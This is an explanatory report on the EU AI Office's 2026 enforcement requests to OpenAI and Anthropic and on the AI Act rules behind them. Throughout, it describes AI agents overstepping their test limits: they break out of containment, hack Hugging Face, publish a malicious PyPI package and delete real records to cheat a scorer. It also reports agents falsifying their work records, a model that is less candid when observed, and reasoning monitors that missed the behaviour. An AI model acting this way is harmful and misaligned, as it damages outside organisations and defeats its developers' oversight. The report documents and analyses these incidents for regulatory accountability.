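# The EU AI Office's October 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as a first test of enforcement against frontier AI developers

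## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models and who enforces them

In the summer of 2026, AI models that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the open internet and broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed attacks on three organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers under the EU's AI Act and involve no finding of wrongdoing. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*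 (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions, which concern how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies have replied. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings, which can end in a fine, might open that month or in January.

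The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for such companies only on 2 August, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as a first test of those rules.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its text concerns AI systems, meaning finished products with an interface, and sorts them by the risk of what they do. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as border control. Chatbot makers must tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves all other AI systems unregulated, a group the European Commission estimated at 85% of the total when it prepared the law.

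A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, on which many of those products run. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu shows alongside the text of *Article 55*, covers models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come to market, and lawyers disagree over whether that exception covers a model that escapes during a test.

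The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules also gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is low, since it is the amount of computing typically needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

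AI agents carried out the break-ins. An agent is an AI model set up to do tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. The Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system as well. The rules for both then apply to it.

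The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). The Commission also counts a company's internal use of a model where that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The duties apply wherever the company has its headquarters. A provider from outside the EU has to appoint an authorised representative inside it, and Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a lab with a US address is still within the regulator's reach.

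Much of this comes from Commission guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that contests a fine could also end up contesting the Commission's reading of the law.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 sets out the basic obligations. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep technical documentation of its model and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

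These duties are mostly paperwork, but they are relevant to a break-in because the technical documentation must cover the model's testing process and the results of its evaluation. The AI Office can therefore ask a company for a good deal of information about how it tests a model that is on the market, without first showing that the model is dangerous. Companies cannot leave this material out on the ground that it contains trade secrets, because the Act requires the authorities to keep it confidential.

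Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The European Commission describes systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its notice of 3 August, gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, harmful manipulation, cyber offence and loss of control. The break-ins relate to both cyber offence and loss of control, because the models attacked other people's computers from test environments that were supposed to contain them.

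The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The model may have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That threshold is a hundred times the one at which a model normally starts to count as general-purpose.

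The provider has the burden of rebutting the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that the model will cross it, which can be well before training ends. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when the provider hears of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the presumption does not delay them.

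A threshold set as a fixed number of operations also becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In the meantime, the Commission can designate individual models that fall below it. A model's degree of autonomy and its use of tools, the features that turn a language model into an agent, can be decisive in that choice.

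Once a model is in the class, Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider has to document the results.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they arise from the development of the model, its release or its use.
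3. Keep track of serious incidents, and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay and to national authorities where appropriate.
4. Protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty refers to development as well as release and use, so on its face it applies while a company is still working on a model. Lawyers disagree about how this fits with the exception for research. The fourth duty concerns more than outside intruders, since the Commission describes its purpose as preventing theft of the model, misuse, and the widespread consequences of a malfunction.

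The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate security. For these details, providers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025, or they can show compliance by other means, which the Commission then assesses.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and they followed the two layers of rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

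### When the duties and the powers began

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers, including fines, began. In the intervening year it worked with providers and promised to treat those that had joined the Code of Practice as acting in good faith if their compliance had gaps. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so one company can have an older model still in transition and a newer one already subject to full enforcement.

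Both companies disclosed their break-ins in July 2026, when their duties under the AI Act already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Commission officials nevertheless said on 31 July that they were in talks with the two companies about the hacking (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

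### Why the Commission supervises these models

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and under the Act every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore both asks the questions and imposes any fine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

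For most other AI systems, the Act relies on authorities in the member states. That would work poorly for a general-purpose model, because the same model is used in products all over the EU and 27 authorities could reach 27 different conclusions about it. The European Commission cites the risk that differing national responses would fragment the single market as a reason for having an AI law at all. It made much the same argument when it proposed in the Digital Omnibus to bring more of the systems built on these models under the AI Office. Systemic risk is another reason for central supervision, because the Act defines it in terms of effects on the EU market or on society as a whole that can spread from a model into everything built on it, and no single national authority sees all of those effects.

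The capacity of national authorities may be another reason for supervising models centrally. The text of the Digital Omnibus, in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), lists delays in setting up national governance among the problems that made the law necessary. The Commission's August notice warns that effective enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources. Neither document gives national capacity as the reason for central supervision, but both suggest that enforcement through national authorities would have started slowly.

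National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information from a model provider on their behalf, and they enforce the Act's transparency rules and bans for most AI systems. However, the AI Office enforces those rules and bans when one company supplies both the model and the system built on it. It therefore supervises the chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic build on their own models, as well as the models themselves.

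The AI Office has sources of information besides what providers choose to send it. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for companies that build on a model to report its provider.

### The Scientific Panel

The Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts because judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge that a public administration may not have. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most are academics, and all serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

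*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes two ways the panel can prompt the Commission to act, in addition to its advisory role. It can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures from the provider, and it can lead to the model being designated as a systemic-risk model. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information if a third of its members, which means at least 20 people, support doing so, but the AI Office may refuse. Individual experts can also evaluate models for the Commission.

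On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, it covered incidents in which people had lost control of models, and technical developments in monitorability (how far people can still follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The Commission's page on the panel does not report an outcome. On 12 October the press published an interview in which Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had received requests. Until then the Commission had confirmed only that it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported in September.

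## The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer has a model attack practice targets to measure how well it can hack. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model will need. They run these tests with some safeguards switched off, because the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking would hide what the model can do. With the filters off, the main protection for outsiders is the test environment, a computer system meant to be cut off from the internet. At OpenAI, agents broke out of the test environment, while at Anthropic the environment had been open to the internet all along and nobody had noticed.

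### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of the first incident. The incident happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called the flag, as proof. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before, and some of them may be impossible. OpenAI ran the evaluation on large numbers of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's research network, and they used that service to communicate with one another and to get out of the test environment.

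OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. During May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with the known holes closed, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

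According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. The repair therefore fixed a faulty service but did not address the agents' behaviour. One of the models being tested had been in training while the message board and the internet access existed, and its agents soon recreated both.

On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and over the next few days they found more previously unknown flaws. They turned to Hugging Face because it seemed likely to host material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production infrastructure, using login credentials already exposed on the public internet and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and took full control of at least one. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and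 internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

About 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, many of which contained ideas for cheating on the test.

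The models carried out the whole attack to cheat on a test. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had been after the solutions. On METR's slightly different reading of the transcripts, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags but assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

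No human had directed the attack, and the same post quotes agents whose written reasoning described it as unauthorised or unethical. Some declined to take part. Another paused over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward for a correct answer, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

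METR's investigation is the only independent check on this account, and covers only part of it. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit excluded the incidents in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. The account of the missed warnings is therefore based largely on what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

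#### The two models

A research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used carried out most of the intrusion. It is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. On 21 July OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", which suggests OpenAI planned to release it. In an update on 28 July, the company described it as an internal research prototype that was never intended for public release. The difference could matter because many duties under the AI Act depend on placing a model on the market.

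The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The August report describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available, but the agents in the test ran without the filters that customers' versions have. They played a smaller part in the intrusion, but one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating a method that another agent had found, and a second GPT-5.6 agent copied some private data into a public dataset.

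OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test it built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This is some reassurance about the product, but it is less relevant to the risk from testing because OpenAI deliberately leaves these safeguards out of such evaluations.

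#### Detection and response

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It had informed law enforcement.

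The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which the agents were by then also attacking. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched the stolen ones. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

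By 28 July OpenAI had counted four customer accounts on four other companies' services that its models had also used during the incident, and a few more that they had accessed in other evaluations. The August report describes two cases in detail. In one, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. In the other, agents stored data and attack tools in an account at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

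OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the blog post it wrote "should have". Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The facts in the technical report support the stronger wording. Staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, and they restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

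OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since promised changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. It is putting high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network isolation, and it now requires the reasoning monitors whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. Staff must pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The change that most directly addresses the decisions of June and July is that OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting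 it. It is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. OpenAI halted all work with the research model on 25 July, and its largest planned training run that rewards models for completing tasks was still on hold in late August.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It tried to notify the three victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

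The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run evaluations for AI developers. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet, and the instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Neither company had checked the connections carefully enough or watched the tests as they ran.

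In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. The four cases are:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
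- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
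- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after finding no way to abort its task.

Anthropic's first search had missed the January case because the AI agent used to search the transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity. This search was much wider than the first, but it still relied on an Anthropic model to detect misconduct by other Anthropic models. By September the company had notified all the affected parties.

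The assessment leaves out another incident involving Claude Mythos 5, reported on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

#### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), reasoning that the models had been told they were in a simulation and arguably had reason to believe it. But in September it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls "biased reasoning".

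The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model received during the run and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about its situation kept it from concluding that the systems were real.

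Researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the target was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but kept attacking about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the replays. These results weaken the defence that the instructions had simply misled the model.

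The new assessment also undercut Anthropic's most encouraging finding from July, that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped on its own. When researchers replayed that run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped by chance. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

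Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. However, Mythos 5 was not consistently candid about what it thought it was doing. When researchers paused the run and asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when they presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

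One of Anthropic's tests bears directly on the Commission's question about whether models are becoming harder to monitor. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI's remedy relies heavily on monitors that read reasoning, so the weakness could affect both companies, although OpenAI's systems also examine a model's actions.

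Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI.

### How the cases compare for a regulator

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
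|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agents broke out through flaws in an internal service | A configuration error left the tests connected to the internet |
| Models | Internal research model (most of the intrusion), GPT-5.6 Sol | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, internal research model |
| Known victims | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Three unnamed organisations, plus third parties in the January incident |
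| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| From break-in to publication | 8 to 10 days | Over three months for the earliest of the first three, over seven for the fourth |
| EU organisations named as victims | None | None |

A regulator could find fault with either company's precautions. Anthropic's mistake was more basic, and checking the network connections before the tests would probably have caught it. OpenAI's agents had to defeat real barriers, but the company had seen them do so before and continued anyway. OpenAI's case also involved far more agents working together and more effort to deceive. METR found that agents had researched how to tamper with the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders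 and monitors, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers.

Neither company can argue that only experimental models were involved. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, and Anthropic writes that its "production models" took harmful actions against real systems. But Anthropic runs these evaluations before release, so a model now on sale may not have been on sale when the break-in happened. OpenAI has a further argument, because a model it never meant to sell did most of the damage. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model.

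OpenAI went public much sooner after its main intrusion than Anthropic did after its incidents, but it had little choice, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and was investigating it. Both companies moved fairly quickly once they knew what their models had done. OpenAI published a day after connecting its models to the attack, and Anthropic published six days after finding its first three cases. Both took longer to notice the activity than to disclose it. Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about seven months. OpenAI's agents were using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May, more than two months before the July announcement, although the company has no evidence that this earlier activity was connected to the July intrusion.

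The effects on the EU are the least documented part of both cases. The companies' answers to the Commission on this point are not public. Hugging Face's French founders and Paris office do not establish where the harm occurred. OpenAI's report does not identify the four cloud regions where agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers. Anthropic has withheld its victims' names to protect them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted, or any of the 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package, was in the EU.

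## The requests for information of August and October 2026

The AI Office first used its power to demand information in late August 2026, when it asked some developers of advanced models about security and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In October it sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, including whether anyone in the EU was affected. Press reports often treated the two rounds as one, and a few wrongly described the October requests as the opening of formal proceedings.

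### How a request for information works

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask companies for information but could not punish a refusal. In June Virkkunen said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the Office had its full powers, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

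A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, and set a deadline, which the Act lets the Commission choose. It must also warn the company of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company can have its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the Act's main duties. This is stricter than the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which caps fines at 1% of a company's turnover for a misleading answer and 6% for a breach of its main duties.

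The Digital Services Act also distinguishes between a simple request and a request by decision. The Commission can fine a platform for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. To fine a platform for not responding, the Commission must first adopt a formal decision demanding the information, and the platform can challenge that decision in court. Article 91 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, describes only one kind of request, and Article 101 makes any failure to comply punishable.

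In practice, the Commission may still proceed in two steps. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with a new one, after which the company faces a fine for not replying. The Act allows this, since it does not oblige the Commission to fine a company at the first missed deadline. A second request would also make it easier to show that the company's silence was intentional or negligent.

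The Commission can ask about the tests without first deciding whether the Act covers a model that escapes during one, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have models on the EU market and have to show how they manage the risks. A company could refuse to answer a question on the grounds that it goes beyond what the Commission needs to assess compliance, but if the Commission disagreed, it could fine the company for refusing.

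### The August round

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen described them in an interview that Euractiv published two days later. She did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The Commission sent formal requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training content, or none. Some of the companies that received requests had not published the required form, and others had not answered the Commission's earlier informal questions about copyright.

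Later reports often gave a figure of more than 30 for the whole August round, but in Virkkunen's account it refers to the copyright questions. It therefore does not show how many companies had to answer questions about safety. She confirmed only that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

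The safety questions covered three topics:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Virkkunen's main concern was to stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. An AI agent could do this by copying a model's parameters to a computer outside the developer's control, and the model it copied could be its own.
- **External evaluation.** The Commission asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company.
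- **Monitoring of use.** The Commission asked how developers keep watch over what people do with a model after its release.

All three topics are relevant to the break-ins, but security is the most relevant because the test environment at both companies failed to contain the models. The question about external evaluation matters because outsiders otherwise depend on what the developer chooses to tell them, as METR's restricted investigation at OpenAI showed.

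Monitoring of use, as Virkkunen described it in August, fits the break-ins least well because they happened in the companies' own tests, with no customer involved. A company could have answered the Commission fully and truthfully about how it monitors its customers without mentioning how it monitors its own experiments. The AI Office had to ask more specific questions to learn about the experiments.

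### The warnings of 11 September

More incidents came to light in early September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and researchers published an account of an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software package repository. On 11 September a journalist raised the incidents at the Commission's daily press briefing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

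Regnier also said that the AI Act was no longer just "a set of rules on paper". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents.

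But Regnier did not announce any new measure against OpenAI or Anthropic, and said the Commission was in close contact with both. Cornelißen cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the August requests had gone mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission therefore seems to have been dealing with the two companies mostly through talks, even while its spokesperson was discussing recalls.

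The Commission also declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. This could matter later, because some of the models in the break-ins were internal prototypes or early versions.

### October: the companies' names and the incidents

Virkkunen named the two companies in an interview with the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on the afternoon of 9 October, and Inside IT published a fuller version three days later. Virkkunen added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

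In the same interview, Virkkunen suggested that some AI companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing. But she argued that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She saw a clear danger that competition would push companies to release products they had not tested enough. She thought the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, but expected more serious ones later, such as the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons.

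On 9 October Virkkunen also opened the special meeting of the Scientific Panel. She said in her remarks, published by the Commission as SPEECH/26/2148, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she again described three topics. In August she had described security mainly in terms of theft, but this time she included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

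That day Virkkunen also said the AI Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her confidence is easier to justify for the Commission's power to request information than for its power to punish, because a fine over the break-ins would depend on whether the Act covers testing, which is disputed.

On 14 October Virkkunen spoke at the International AI Summit in Dublin (SPEECH/26/2150). She said that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, and listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use as subjects of its requests. Bot Mutiny says that she disclosed in this speech that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, but Constantin notes that she did not name any companies.

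She was more pointed with reporters in Dublin, telling them the incidents had shown that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. She also thought that companies were spending too little time and money on testing when models had become so capable that they were getting harder to evaluate. Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026), which carries an AFP report, quotes her as saying that experts therefore need enough time to test the models.

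That time pressure is a reason for the AI Office to ask about external evaluation as well as security. Outside evaluators who get only a few days with a model shortly before release may miss dangerous behaviour even when they have full access.

#### Why the AI Office wanted more than the companies had volunteered

Luca Bertuzzi's report for Euronews, published on the morning of the Dublin speech, connected the requests to the summer's break-ins. It is also the source for the claim that the AI Office had found the volunteered documents insufficient. The Next Web had not independently verified the report when Constantin wrote about it on 17 October.

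The Commission later confirmed its main questions in a news article of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The article describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic "on recent loss-of-control incidents". They covered every instance in which a model had breached containment and any effects on the EU.

These questions indicate what information the AI Office still lacked. The companies had published long accounts of the main incidents, but these did not show whether any victims were in the EU. The documents the companies gave the AI Office privately may have contained more, but according to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission still wanted more detail on this point.

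The request for every breach of containment also makes sense because a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure learns only about the incidents a company has looked for and decided to report. Both companies had found more affected organisations after their first announcements, though this does not suggest that either was hiding something.

A formal request also changes the company's incentives. When a company volunteers a document, it is hard to show that leaving something out broke any rule, unless the Act separately required the company to report it. But the company can be fined for negligently omitting the same information from its reply to an Article 91 request, so it has a strong reason to search its records thoroughly before replying.

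The European Commission says the Scientific Panel has "contributed questions" to the requests since its meeting on 9 October. The panel seems to have been advising the AI Office rather than using its own right to ask for such a request. Its advice was probably valuable in a first case, because asking precise questions about how models escape a test environment, or whether they are becoming harder to monitor, takes technical knowledge. A company can answer a vague question correctly without revealing much.

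### Which request came first

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in the requests of 24 August. The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were the first known use of those powers over specific incidents. Euronews used the phrase "first enforcement test" to refer to the limits of the rules, because the case raises the question of whether they apply to a model that escapes during testing.

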